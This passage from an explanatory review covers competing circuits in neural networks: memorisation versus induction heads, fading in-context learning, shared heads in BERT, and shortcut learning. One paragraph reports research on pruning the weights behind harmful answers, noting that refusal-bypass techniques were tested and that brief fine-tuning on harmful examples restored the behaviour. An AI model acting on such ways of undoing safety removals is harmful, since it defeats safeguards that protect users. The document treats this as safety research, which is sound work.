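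Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to a race between memorising and forming an induction head. Above the threshold, the induction head formed at about the same time regardless of the number of chains, but memorising took longer when there were more. If a network memorises first, gradient starvation holds back the induction head. They trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains with different seeds. Some formed an induction head early and others had none after 50,000 steps, with few cases in between.

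They also changed how quickly the network learned each competing mechanism. In one experiment, they cut the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous state by 90%. This slowed learning of the induction head without changing what the network could compute, and the threshold roughly doubled. In another, they gave the second layer of neurons the identity of the chain that had produced each sequence, which sped up memorising and raised the threshold about tenfold. The first experiment is the cleaner test of speed, because supplying the chain's identity makes memorising easier as well as faster.

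Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, had worked out the mathematics of such a race for a simpler network with one attention layer. It had to label an item as +1 or −1 after seeing N labelled items, one of which was the same item. The training data contained K items with fixed labels. In their model, attention performs in-context learning, a separate block of neurons memorises, and the two add their logits. Two numbers describe the attention: β, which measures how sharply it picks out the matching item, and w, the strength with which it copies the label. Early in training they change at these rates:

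- rate of change of w ≈ (c/N) × (e^β − c₂w)
- rate of change of β ≈ (c/N) × we^β

Here c is the average probability that the memorising block, working alone, gives to the wrong label, and c₂ is a number between 0 and 1. c starts at about a half. As the block memorises, c falls towards zero, which slows the growth of both w and β. In-context learning appears only if it forms before this slowdown.

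The generalising circuit takes time proportional to N to form. Nguyen and Reddy found that memorisation time grows roughly as K^0.7. Setting the two times equal gives a threshold for K proportional to N^(1/0.7), or about N^1.43. When they trained real transformers with different values of N, the measured exponent was 1.41. This agreement strongly supports the race explanation, because they had measured memorisation time in separate experiments.

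The formation time also depends exponentially on the starting value of β, so small differences between seeds can decide the outcome near the threshold. For N = 100, the threshold was around 10,000 items, but the memorising block could learn at least 50,000, so its capacity did not set the threshold. Capacity can matter in other networks, because if a network can't memorise all its data, c never reaches zero, and in this model in-context learning always forms eventually.

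### How long generalisation lasts

Winning the race did not make the induction head permanent. In the networks of Gibson and colleagues, training continued to reward any improvement on the K training chains, and the task recognition head slowly took over. They measured the time from the appearance of pair generalising until the training loss fell below the best loss that pair generalising can reach, which requires some memorising. This time followed a power law:

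duration ∝ (7,000 − K)^(−2)

By this formula, without the fit's linear offset, generalisation lasts four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 36 times as long with 6,000. The duration becomes infinite at the upper threshold of about 7,000 chains, above which the network should generalise however long it trains.

No finite experiment can confirm that generalisation lasts forever, so the upper threshold is an extrapolation. A separate estimate was fairly close. With more than about 256 chains, the networks memorised only some of them, and the share they memorised fell as K increased. If the trend continues, that share reaches zero at about 5,000 chains.

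Gibson and colleagues argue that the upper threshold reflects limited capacity to represent and retrieve tasks. They built a reduced network with only the essential parts of the task recognition head and varied the size of those parts. The threshold rose roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector. Removing one hidden layer from the part that turns the task vector into a prediction cut the threshold tenfold, but changing the depth of the part that encodes pairs had little effect. The main difficulty is therefore retrieving the right table rather than recognising the chain. Weight decay may also contribute, since they trained the full transformers with a small amount of it and storing more tables probably takes larger weights.

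The reduced network also generalised when it was trained on enough chains and its task vector had at least about 100 numbers, one for each probability in a table. Under these conditions, a task recognition head can estimate the probabilities of a new chain without an induction head, so it is not always a memorising circuit.

In the model of Nguyen and Reddy, weight decay makes generalisation fade. Once in-context learning has formed, the loss is roughly me^(−w) + λw²/2, where m measures the error that the memorising block still makes and λ is the penalty on w. The loss is lowest when we^w = m/λ. With λ = 0.001, this w is 5.2 when m is 1, 1.7 when m is 0.01 and 0.09 when m is 0.0001. As memorisation improves, the copied label does less to reduce the loss, and the penalty shrinks w towards zero. Without a penalty on w, in-context learning does not fade in this model.

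This cannot be the whole explanation, because the networks that Singh and colleagues trained on characters lost in-context learning without any weight decay. Singh and colleagues suggest that the two circuits competed for space in the values passed between layers. Wider networks lost in-context learning more slowly. When the researchers trained each strategy separately, width consistently helped only in-weights learning, so the slower loss probably came from reduced interference between the circuits. Nguyen and Reddy's model treats the circuits as independent and so leaves out this interference. That assumption may fail in other networks, because *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports that in-context learning shares second-layer attention heads with the strategy that replaces it.

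### Trading loss against complexity

Other researchers explain the same sequence without tracking how each circuit grows. They propose that training favours simple solutions at first and accurate ones later. A generalising solution can be simpler because it doesn't have to store every training task, while a memorising one fits the training tasks better.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this into a formula. They treat the network's prediction as a weighted average of an ideal memoriser and an ideal generaliser, where the odds in favour of the memoriser are given by

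log odds = γT^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔC

T is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memoriser's training loss is, and ΔC is a penalty for its greater complexity. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each ideal predictor needs and measuring the compressed size. Early in training, the penalty is larger than the first term, so the network generalises. The first term grows with T and eventually outweighs the penalty, which favours memorising.

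The switch comes when the log odds reach zero, at

T = (ΔC / (γΔL))^(1/(1−α))

More tasks make the memoriser more complex (raising ΔC) and usually reduce its advantage in loss (ΔL). Both changes delay the switch to memorisation, and the exponent magnifies the delay. If α were 0.5, doubling ΔC/ΔL would make generalisation last four times as long. If ΔL became very small, the time before the switch could approach infinity.

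The researchers tested the formula on linear regression, classification and predicting the colour of balls drawn from an urn. For each task they fitted only three numbers, α, γ and an exponent inside ΔC, across 11 training runs. The formula closely matched the transformers' predictions, including in runs they had not used for fitting. In linear regression, it explained an average of 97% of the variation across many versions of the set-up. This is impressive for so few parameters, but it mainly shows that the formula describes the networks' behaviour. The fitted numbers absorb the effects of the network and its training method, so a good fit does not show that complexity itself caused the switch.

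*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that estimate a linear rule from up to 16 noisy examples. A network can use a general method, ridge regression, which is a standard way of fitting a line to noisy data and works for any rule. It can also use a specialised method, which assumes that the rule is one of those used in training. With 16 to 128 training rules, the networks first approached ridge regression and later specialised. With 182 or 256 they finished between the two methods, and with 362 or more they stayed close to ridge regression.

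To measure complexity, Carroll and colleagues changed the trained weights slightly and recorded how much the loss rose. A solution that tolerates many small changes counts as simple. They borrow a result from Bayesian statistics, in which the penalty for higher loss grows in proportion to the number of examples n, while the penalty for complexity grows only as log n. Suppose the specialised solution has a loss that is 0.01 lower and a complexity that is 20 higher. The general solution is preferable until n reaches about 20,000. With a loss difference of only 0.001, it is preferable until about 250,000.

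Their measurements only partly fit this account. The specialised networks became more complex as the number of rules increased, and their complexity overtook that of ridge regression at about the point where temporary generalisation began. But the measured complexity stopped rising once there were more than 32 rules, which the researchers had not expected. The theory also implies that the general solution should always lose in the end, so it does not explain why networks with 362 or more rules never left it. This version also does not cover grokking, where a complex solution gives way to a simpler one with the same training loss.

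### Speed, capacity or simplicity

The experiments on the lower threshold favour speed as the explanation. Slowing the formation of the induction head moved the threshold, although it changed neither the complexity of the competing solutions nor the lowest loss each could reach. Different random seeds also led to opposite outcomes near the threshold, even though the tradeoff between loss and complexity was the same for every network. Simplicity may still matter indirectly if simple circuits tend to form faster. In that case, the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues could predict the winner accurately even though the circuits' relative speed determines it.

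The evidence that capacity sets the upper threshold is less decisive. The ideal pair memoriser keeps its advantage over a wide range of K, so a transformer with unlimited capacity should eventually memorise. Wurgaft and colleagues can explain lasting generalisation without a capacity limit, because the switch to memorising may take impractically long when the two strategies make almost the same predictions. The two explanations can therefore predict the same result over a finite training run. Changing the network's capacity while keeping the tasks fixed can help distinguish them, and the reduced network showed a large effect. However, Wurgaft and colleagues can represent a larger network as one with a smaller penalty for complexity, so this result does not rule out their account.

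Making a network wider does not consistently favour either strategy. Park and colleagues found that a network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before pair generalising appeared, probably because the extra width sped up memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues also saw more memorising with wider layers, but in the character task, extra width helped in-context learning last longer. Width may therefore both speed up memorising and reduce interference between circuits, and which effect matters more seems to depend on the task.

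### Judging a network from one checkpoint

The circuit that controls a network's output at one checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training, may not control it at the end. Park and colleagues found that a network trained on a moderate number of chains can first rely on those chains, then generalise, and then slowly return to relying on them. In the last stage, the researchers could reconstruct the training tables from the layers of neurons, which they could not do while the network was generalising.

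The training loss is a poor guide to this decline, because it can fall smoothly while performance on new tasks gets worse. Park and colleagues still predicted the decline from the network's behaviour on training chains, by describing its predictions as a weighted average of the four strategies and tracking the weights. With 64 chains, weight moved from pair generalising to pair memorising after about 1,000 steps, and the changing weights predicted the loss on new chains. This method works only when researchers already know the competing strategies.

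A long period of stable generalisation does not show that the circuit is permanent. By the power law above, a network with 6,000 chains could generalise for 30 times as long as a network with 1,000 chains takes to start memorising, and still memorise later. Singh and colleagues recommend testing in-context learning throughout training, and sometimes stopping while the training loss is still falling.

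## Are the competitors really separate circuits?

In most accounts of circuit competition, including the models of Varma and colleagues and of Nguyen and Reddy, each circuit has its own parts. In a real network, competing circuits may share attention heads or neurons. Strengthening one circuit may then help the other, and deleting a shared part to remove an unwanted circuit also damages the other.

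Ablation is a simple way to test whether two circuits are separate. If they are, removing either one should leave the other working. If they share a part, removing that part should harm both.

### A network with separate circuits

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, found a clear case of separate circuits. They trained a network with one hidden layer on half of a modular addition table, after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones that the network could only memorise. Without regularisation, the network reproduced nearly all of the random answers and also got nearly all held-out pairs right, so it was memorising and generalising at once.

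The trigonometric algorithm needs neurons whose weights form waves. To find them, Doshi and colleagues rewrote each neuron's weights as a sum of waves and calculated

inverse participation ratio = Σ s⁴ / (Σ s²)²

where s is the size of each wave. The ratio is 1 for a single wave, 1/4 for four waves of equal size, and close to zero for weights with no pattern. The neurons fell into two groups, one with high ratios and one with low ratios.

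When the researchers removed neurons starting with the lowest ratios, the network stopped giving the random answers but stayed accurate on held-out pairs. Starting with the highest ratios had the opposite effect, so each group of neurons could work without the other.

A more recent experiment on another grokking task also fits the idea that circuits compete. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) splits a network's logits into a part with the mathematical structure of the task and a remainder that stores training answers. In 20 runs, the remainder fell to zero only as held-out accuracy rose sharply. For most of the delay before generalisation, the structured part was concentrated in a component that later lost out to another, so there was also competition within the structured part.

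Separate circuits can use the same neurons at different times. With enough weight decay, nearly all the neurons in Doshi and colleagues' networks ended up with high ratios, which the researchers interpret as memorising neurons turning into generalising ones. Attention heads in transformers can also change roles.

### A mixture of memorising and copying

In *Strategy Coopetition* (2025), Singh and colleagues examined the internals of small transformers that learned in-context learning and then lost it. The training set had 12,800 characters, made up of handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection and flipped and rotated copies of them. Each character had 20 drawings and one fixed label. Each input was two labelled drawings followed by an unlabelled drawing of one of those characters. The network had two layers of eight attention heads each and no layers of neurons.

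Singh and colleagues used four tests to distinguish in-context learning from strategies that rely on stored knowledge. In the examples below, character A always had the label 310 during training and character B always had 725, and the last drawing shows A.

| Test | The two labelled drawings | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | A labelled 0, B labelled 1 | Copying the label of the matching drawing |
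| In-weights | Two other characters with their usual labels | Producing A's label from memory alone |
| Hybrid | Two other characters, one of them labelled 310 | Recognising A's label among those in the input |
| Flip | A labelled 725, B labelled 310 | Which strategy is in control |

The flip test is especially informative because the strategies give different answers. A network that copies from the input answers 725, and one that relies on stored knowledge answers 310. The researchers counted 725 as correct, so an accuracy of 1 means that in-context learning fully determines the answers, and 0 means that stored knowledge does. The other tests can detect a strategy even when it has little influence on the final answer.

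In-context learning dominated early in training. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, both strategies were present and the network gradually shifted to relying on stored knowledge. It learned to recognise a character's label in the input, but it hardly ever produced a label that was missing from the input. After training, it scored 98.7% on the hybrid test, where random guessing gives 50%. On the in-weights test, it scored only 0.08% even in a run 16 times as long, against 0.008% for random guessing.

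Singh and colleagues call this hybrid strategy context-constrained in-weights learning. It depends on both the input and stored knowledge, so even the strategies are less distinct than the contrast between in-context and in-weights learning implies.

### The same heads in a new role

The network's in-context learning used an induction head, with first-layer heads attending from each label to the drawing just before it. Under the hybrid strategy, the second-layer heads still matched a position and copied the label there, but the first-layer heads now attended to the label itself instead of the drawing. Singh and colleagues believe the first-layer heads turn each label into something like a typical drawing of its character, which the second layer can match as before. They could not check this directly.

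To locate the change, they combined weights from different points in the same run. When they put the final second-layer and output weights into earlier checkpoints, the networks behaved almost exactly as before, except at the very start of training, and in-context learning still rose and fell. When they fixed the first half of the network at one checkpoint and took the second half from later ones, the behaviour stopped changing. The switch between strategies therefore happened almost entirely in the first layer.

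The hybrid strategy doesn't require two layers, since a one-layer transformer learned it just as well. The two-layer network still depended heavily on its first layer. When the researchers removed the first layer's contribution to what the second-layer heads matched against, accuracy on the hybrid test fell from 98.7% to 57.5%. Removing its contribution to what those heads copied reduced accuracy to 59.3%. In this network, the hybrid strategy apparently kept a two-layer design that it shared with in-context learning, although a simpler one would have worked.

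### How one strategy helps another to form

Sharing may also explain why in-context learning appears at all when the network eventually uses another strategy. Singh and colleagues trained a network on sequences in which the labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so only in-context learning could work. The network made little progress for a long time. In-context learning developed much faster on the ordinary data, where the network could also use the hybrid strategy.

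The researchers then gave a new network the second-layer and output weights from the end of an ordinary run and kept those weights fixed. This network learned quickly on the data that allowed only in-context learning. But in-context learning had been present earlier in the ordinary run, so it might have shaped the weights that later helped the new network learn it.

To rule this out, they took weights from a run on data that allowed only the hybrid strategy. Weights saved between about 9.8 million and 31.5 million training sequences enabled a new network to learn in-context learning, while earlier and later ones did not. The shared parts had probably not yet formed in the early weights, and the late weights had probably become too specialised. This is strong evidence of cooperation, because in-context learning would have been useless in the original run. All the weights came from one run,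 so the exact limits may differ in others.

The help seems to go mainly from the hybrid strategy to in-context learning. When Singh and colleagues stopped first-layer heads from attending to the previous item, in-context learning never appeared, but the hybrid strategy developed at about the usual time. To test whether in-context learning had depended on lucky initial weights, they retrained the network from the same starting point with the three first-layer heads most responsible for in-context learning switched off. It still appeared, only slightly later.

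The hybrid strategy can also prevent in-context learning. The researchers took complete networks from the hybrid-only run and continued training them on the ordinary data. Networks taken early in the run temporarily learned in context, but those taken late never did. The researchers call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", a term from game theory.

### A model of rivals with shared parts

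Singh and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a small mathematical model, in which gradient descent adjusts four vectors (lists of numbers) to minimise

loss = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

The stars mark the values that the vectors should reach. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a circuit works only if all three of its parts are right. Each term has a counterpart in the transformer:

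- The first bracket contains the error of the in-context circuit, which consists of a, b and c. The constant μ is the small disadvantage that remains even when this circuit is perfect.
- The factor after the multiplication sign is the error of the hybrid circuit, which consists of d, b and c. Both circuits use b and c, which represent the shared second layer.
- The last term penalises the network for having both a and d. It represents the conflict between the two roles of the first-layer heads, and α sets its strength.

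The model multiplies the two errors, so improving either circuit reduces the loss. To see which outcome the model favours, suppose that b and c are already correct, every target vector has length 1, and μ and α are both 0.1, as in the researchers' simulation.

| Circuits present | Product of errors | Conflict | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| In-context only | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
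| Both | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hybrid only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The in-context circuit alone removes about 91% of the loss. It also forms faster, because a has 20 entries and d has 160. The hybrid circuit grows slowly and removes the remaining 0.1 of loss, and the conflict term then pushes a back to zero. If μ is zero, the in-context circuit can remove all the loss by itself, so it wins permanently.

In most of the 12 simulations, in-context learning rose and then faded, though a few never got past the initial plateau. The hybrid circuit also got slightly worse just as the in-context circuit was nearly complete, and the researchers then found a similar setback in the transformer's own loss curve. Because they built the sharing, the speeds and the final preference into the model, the simulations show that these assumptions are enough to produce the pattern, but not that they are the only possible cause.

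The model did lead to a way to make in-context learning last. In the ordinary data, the matching drawing was usually a different version of the same character, which made matching harder for the in-context circuit. The hybrid circuit avoided this by comparing the last drawing with a label that never changed. Singh and colleagues therefore made the matching drawing identical to the last one, which should bring μ close to zero. In-context learning then remained dominant until the end of training.

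The change also worked in 12-layer transformers like those in the 2023 experiments. In-context learning showed no sign of declining in these larger models, which supports the earlier suspicion that it fades because the alternative can reach a slightly lower loss. The details of the small networks may be less general. For example, when the researchers added layers of neurons, in-context learning sometimes faded and then returned.

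### Role changes in language models

Attention heads also seem to change roles in language models. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, which produce a compact code for the task that the examples demonstrate. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights and followed seven of them through training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became strong function vector heads had earlier behaved like induction heads, but no heads changed in the opposite direction.

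Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may be a stepping stone to the more complex function vector heads. Alternatively, some heads may perform both functions, and their induction behaviour may only seem to decline as they develop the second. They favour the first explanation, partly because removing function vector heads with little induction behaviour still badly damaged in-context learning. However, some function vector heads never behaved like induction heads, and the study did not test whether function vector heads would still form if induction heads were removed during training.

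Shared heads can also mislead researchers about which circuit matters. Removing the strongest induction heads reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the input, but most of the damage came from heads that were also among the top function vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt spared those heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights reduced accuracy about as much as removing heads at random.

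### Shortcuts inside a generalising network

In the Omniglot network, two strategies shared a layer. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, found a closer relationship, in which generalisation seems to depend on a shortcut. They further trained BERT, an early language model, on two tasks. The inference task (MNLI) was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and the paraphrase task (QQP) was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing.

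Both tasks allow word overlap as a shortcut, because sentences that share many words often have the same meaning. The researchers tested for it with HANS, a set of examples where the shortcut fails, such as "The doctor advised the president", which does not imply "The president advised the doctor". BERT's accuracy on ordinary inference examples levelled off early, but its accuracy on several kinds of HANS examples rose much later, as in grokking.

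If this were the kind of competition Merrill and colleagues described in sparse parity, BERT should contain separate subnetworks for the shortcut and the rule, and its effective size should fall as it generalises. Bhaskar and colleagues define effective size as the size of the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy on a chosen dataset is within three percentage points of the full model's.

The researchers searched for subnetworks by giving each attention head and each layer of neurons an on-off switch. They kept the weights fixed and replaced the output of any part that was switched off with its average value. For each level of pruning, they ran the search with 12 seeds, looking for switch settings that reproduced the full model's predictions.

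With half of the parts removed, all 12 inference subnetworks came within about three points of the full model's accuracy on ordinary examples, but they differed greatly on HANS. Their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2% on sentences such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not imply that the actor ran. One subnetwork did well on these sentences and badly on swapped subjects and objects, while another did the reverse. With 70% of the parts removed, the subnetworks kept almost nothing except the shortcut but still scored about 75% on ordinary examples.

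The subnetworks overlapped substantially. Nine attention heads appeared in all 24 inference subnetworks, including those that relied entirely on the shortcut. If the 12 smallest had been chosen at random, the expected number of heads shared by all 12 would have been less than 0.0001. Four of the nine heads mostly attended to words that occurred in both sentences, while others attended to neighbouring words or to the marker between sentences. All nine were already present just before BERT began to generalise. The paraphrase subnetworks shared eight heads, five of which were also among the nine shared by the inference subnetworks.

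Effective size also changed in the opposite direction from the grokking prediction, rising sharply on HANS as BERT generalised while staying about the same on ordinary examples. This shows that the generalising solution needed more parts than the shortcut. By itself, it doesn't prove that the circuits shared parts, because a large separate circuit could also have replaced a small one.

The ablations are better evidence of dependence. The table gives percentage accuracy after the researchers removed some of the nine heads from the full model.

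| Heads removed | Ordinary examples | Swapped subject and object | "If" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 33.0 |
| Head 0 in layer 4 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 21.2 |
| That head and two others, in layers 2 and 3 | 80.4 | 3.6 | 20.1 |
| Head 10 in layer 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 41.1 |

Removing three heads almost eliminated BERT's ability to handle swapped subjects and objects, but lowered accuracy on ordinary examples by only 2.9 points. Removing a head outside the nine core heads lowered accuracy on swapped sentences by only 0.5 points on average. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that BERT first learns a core of simple features and then generalises by adding heads that use the core's output.

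This makes sense because a network probably has to find the repeated words before it can notice that the doctor and the president have changed places. But the ablations don't rule out that a head contributes to the shortcut and the rule in unrelated ways. Removing it would then damage both, even if the rule didn't use the shortcut.

Not all nine heads support generalisation. Removing head 10 in layer 10 improved accuracy on the "if" sentences by about 8 points, so this head may really compete with the rule. The effect of removing heads together also depends on the type of sentence. Removing the three heads together lowered accuracy on swapped sentences by 83.1 points, more than the total of 75.8 from removing them one at a time. On "if" sentences, it lowered accuracy by 12.9 points, less than the total of 21.1.

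Bhaskar and colleagues found a similar core of 11 heads in RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, but the effects were smaller. The GPT-2 results were less clear because the model generalised poorly and some of its common heads helped on "if" sentences while others did harm. They warn that models with 7 billion weights or more may generalise differently.

### Whole heads or single weights

The answer also depends on the size of the parts that researchers remove. Bhaskar and colleagues removed heads and layers, and found no subnetwork that generalised as well as the full model once more than 30% of them were gone. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *A Win-win Deal*, removed individual weights instead. They started with a version of BERT that relied on the shortcut and used HANS training examples to choose which weights to keep, without changing the weights' values. With 20 to 70% of the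 weights removed, the remaining subnetworks scored nearly 100% on HANS and close to the full model on ordinary examples.

Two mechanisms could therefore share an attention head and still use different weights within it. But the result does not prove the biased model already contained a complete circuit for the rule, because Liu and colleagues also found subnetworks with very high HANS accuracy in a BERT that had never been trained on the inference task. Choosing which of 84 million weights to keep is a powerful way of learning, so the search may have built much of the solution. For this reason, Bhaskar and colleagues preferred to remove whole heads and layers.

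Without HANS examples to guide the search, the gains are much smaller. Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Debiasing Masks*, also removed individual weights from BERT, but gave less importance to training examples that a deliberately weak model could solve. Accuracy on HANS rose from 62% to about 68%, while accuracy on ordinary examples fell from 84.4% to about 82%. Pruning without this adjustment raised HANS accuracy only to 64%.

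### When competition is the right description

"Competition" is a good description when two circuits push towards different answers and each works without the other. The neurons that memorised random sums and those that performed addition meet both conditions. Stored sums are of little use for adding angles, so building the generalising circuit on the memorising one would have had little benefit.

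"Building on" is a better description when the later mechanism fails without the earlier one, as happened with BERT's handling of swapped sentences. Similarly, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that transformers trained to combine memorised facts followed the same reasoning paths whether or not they had grokked, and that grokking added memorised facts to existing circuits.

"Sharing" is the better word when two strategies use a common part but neither needs the other's output. In the Markov chain networks of Gibson and colleagues, for example, both single-state strategies start from the same count of states but use it differently. Strategies can also share one part of a network and compete for another. In the Omniglot network, they competed for the first layer and shared the second.

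We cannot tell these cases apart from the outcome of training. Both networks trained on sparse parity and BERT succeeded early on ordinary examples and generalised much later, but in sparse parity one subnetwork replaced another, while in BERT the early heads remained necessary.

### Removing an unwanted circuit

The BERT results show that deleting what looks like a shortcut can backfire. Removing the three word-matching heads made the model more dependent on the shortcut, but someone who checked only ordinary accuracy would see a loss of 2.9 points and might think the removal had worked. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes a similar danger. Pruning can disable a circuit or reverse its effect with little change in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. Checking that the circuit's parts are still there can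 also be misleading.

Removal can work when researchers also measure what they need to keep. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), pruning attention heads guided by a language task made models repeat less of their training text word for word, while largely preserving their language ability. Random pruning also reduced this memorisation, but it raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from about 10 to 147.

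Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, made much smaller cuts. They multiplied each weight by its gradient to estimate how much removing it would interfere with harmful answers, then removed the weights with the largest estimated effects, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. Removing 0.0005 to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, greatly reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers used techniques that bypass a model's refusals. Most other abilities remained largely intact, though the models followed instructions somewhat less well and refused more harmless questions about finance.

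The same method could not isolate factual knowledge, so its success depends on how a network has organised the behaviour. Training can change that organisation. Across checkpoints from one model, harmful answers were easier to separate from other abilities after the model was trained to prefer acceptable responses.

Even then, the weights that Orgad and colleagues removed were only a small part of the mechanism. When they kept those weights and removed everything else, the model stopped working, because producing a harmful answer also requires general language ability. A little further training on harmful examples largely restored the behaviour, so removing the weights had disabled a part the behaviour needed but left most of the underlying knowledge in place.

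## When does a shortcut beat the intended rule?

A shortcut circuit computes a general rule other than the intended one, so unlike a memorising circuit, it usually does well on held-out examples too. *Gradient Starvation* illustrates this with a book of chess games in which a red arrow marks each best move. A network could learn to play chess or to follow the arrows, and only a board without arrows would show which it had learned. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of this one problem.

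More data also helps the intended rule less against a shortcut than against memorisation. Memorising extra examples requires larger weights, but a shortcut handles most of them without any increase. Only exceptions, the examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, put the shortcut at a disadvantage, because a network that relies on it must either get them wrong or memorise them. The outcome therefore depends largely on how common exceptions are and how easily the network can learn each rule.

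### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient descent to find simple solutions. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if one class lies to the left and the other to the right, and four if the classes alternate in five bands.

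Researchers trained networks on data with one simple, single-cut feature and 49 complex, five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled feature values among the test examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones together changed nothing. The networks learned the complex features when the researchers removed the simple one.

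The same thing happened with images that showed a handwritten digit above a photograph, with 0 always above a car and 1 always above a truck. Four standard image networks ignored the photographs, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

The networks preferred a simple feature even when it was less reliable. In one experiment, the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of the other features, which had seven bands, could give 100%. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and scored about 94 to 95% on test data, despite a search over learning rates, batch sizes and weight decay. They scored 98.4 to 99.9% on the training data, so instead of learning a seven-band feature, they had apparently memorised most of the examples that the simple feature could not classify.

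### How predictive and how available a feature is

The number of cuts is only one reason a feature might be easy for a network to use. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input.

One study generated data from two hidden numbers, one for the intended (core) feature and one for the shortcut, and multiplied each by a factor before combining them into the input. A larger factor made a feature more available without making it more predictive. The study then compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data, which may also partly use the shortcut. When both features were 90% predictive, networks favored the more available one. When the shortcut was sufficiently more available,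 they favored it even if it was less predictive.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a condition for this preference, using an approximation for very wide networks with one hidden layer. A network with only linear neurons has no bias towards available features. With ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs, it is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of

a × μ

where a is the feature's availability and μ is a measure of its predictivity. For features that are 90% and 85% predictive, μ is about 1.28 and 1.04. The less predictive feature therefore wins if it is more than about 1.24 times as available. The formula gives the direction of the preference but not its strength.

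In images, availability can mean size. A standard image network classifying pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square relied too much on whichever shape was larger. Networks trained to recognise birds also used the background more than its reliability justified. Making the background smaller or removing its colour improved their accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background.

### How a shortcut starves the rule

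A feature that is easy to learn can also hold back the others by leaving little error to train them, an effect called gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* defines one feature as starving another if making the first stronger would lower the network's response to the second at the end of training. The paper proves that when a network in lazy training has two coupled features of unequal strength, the stronger starves the weaker.

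Exceptions limit this effect, as a simple model shows. Suppose that a task has two possible answers and that a shortcut points to the right one in a fraction r of the examples. The shortcut adds s to the logit of the answer it points to. As s grows, the error (1 minus the probability of the right answer) falls on the agreeing examples and rises on the exceptions. The shortcut stops growing when these effects cancel, at s = ln(r/(1 − r)). The error is then 1 − r on each agreeing example and r on each exception. A circuit for the intended rule, which helps on every example, receives a gradient equal to the average error:

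gradient on the rule = r(1 − r) + (1 − r)r = 2r(1 − r)

| Agreement r | Shortcut's final logit s | Gradient on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.18 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.02 |
| 100% | Keeps growing | Falls towards 0 |

A shortcut that is right 90% of the time slows the rule down, while a perfect one eventually leaves it almost no gradient.

A proof for a full network supports the same conclusion. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study inputs made of d values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, a function called XOR. The third value is the shortcut, and it matches the label except in a small share of examples, λ. The shortcut predicts the label by itself, whereas the first two values predict it only when combined.

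LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. It then becomes confident on examples where the shortcut and XOR agree, which slows all further learning and leaves XOR suppressed. If λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as the input length d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on those examples and to zero on exceptions. This happens even with roughly as much data as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. If the share of exceptions stays fixed, they have only preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR as well.

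### When a stronger shortcut helps

According to the simple model, a network should learn the rule most easily when the shortcut agrees with the label only half the time and so carries no information. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a task where larger networks did the opposite.

Each input was a sequence of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the network had to classify their sum as odd or even. The shortcut was to classify the largest number instead. This works for 4, 7, 15, 2 and 9, because the sum (37) and the largest number (15) are both odd. It fails for 3, 8, 14, 2 and 6, because the sum (33) is odd but the largest number (14) is even.

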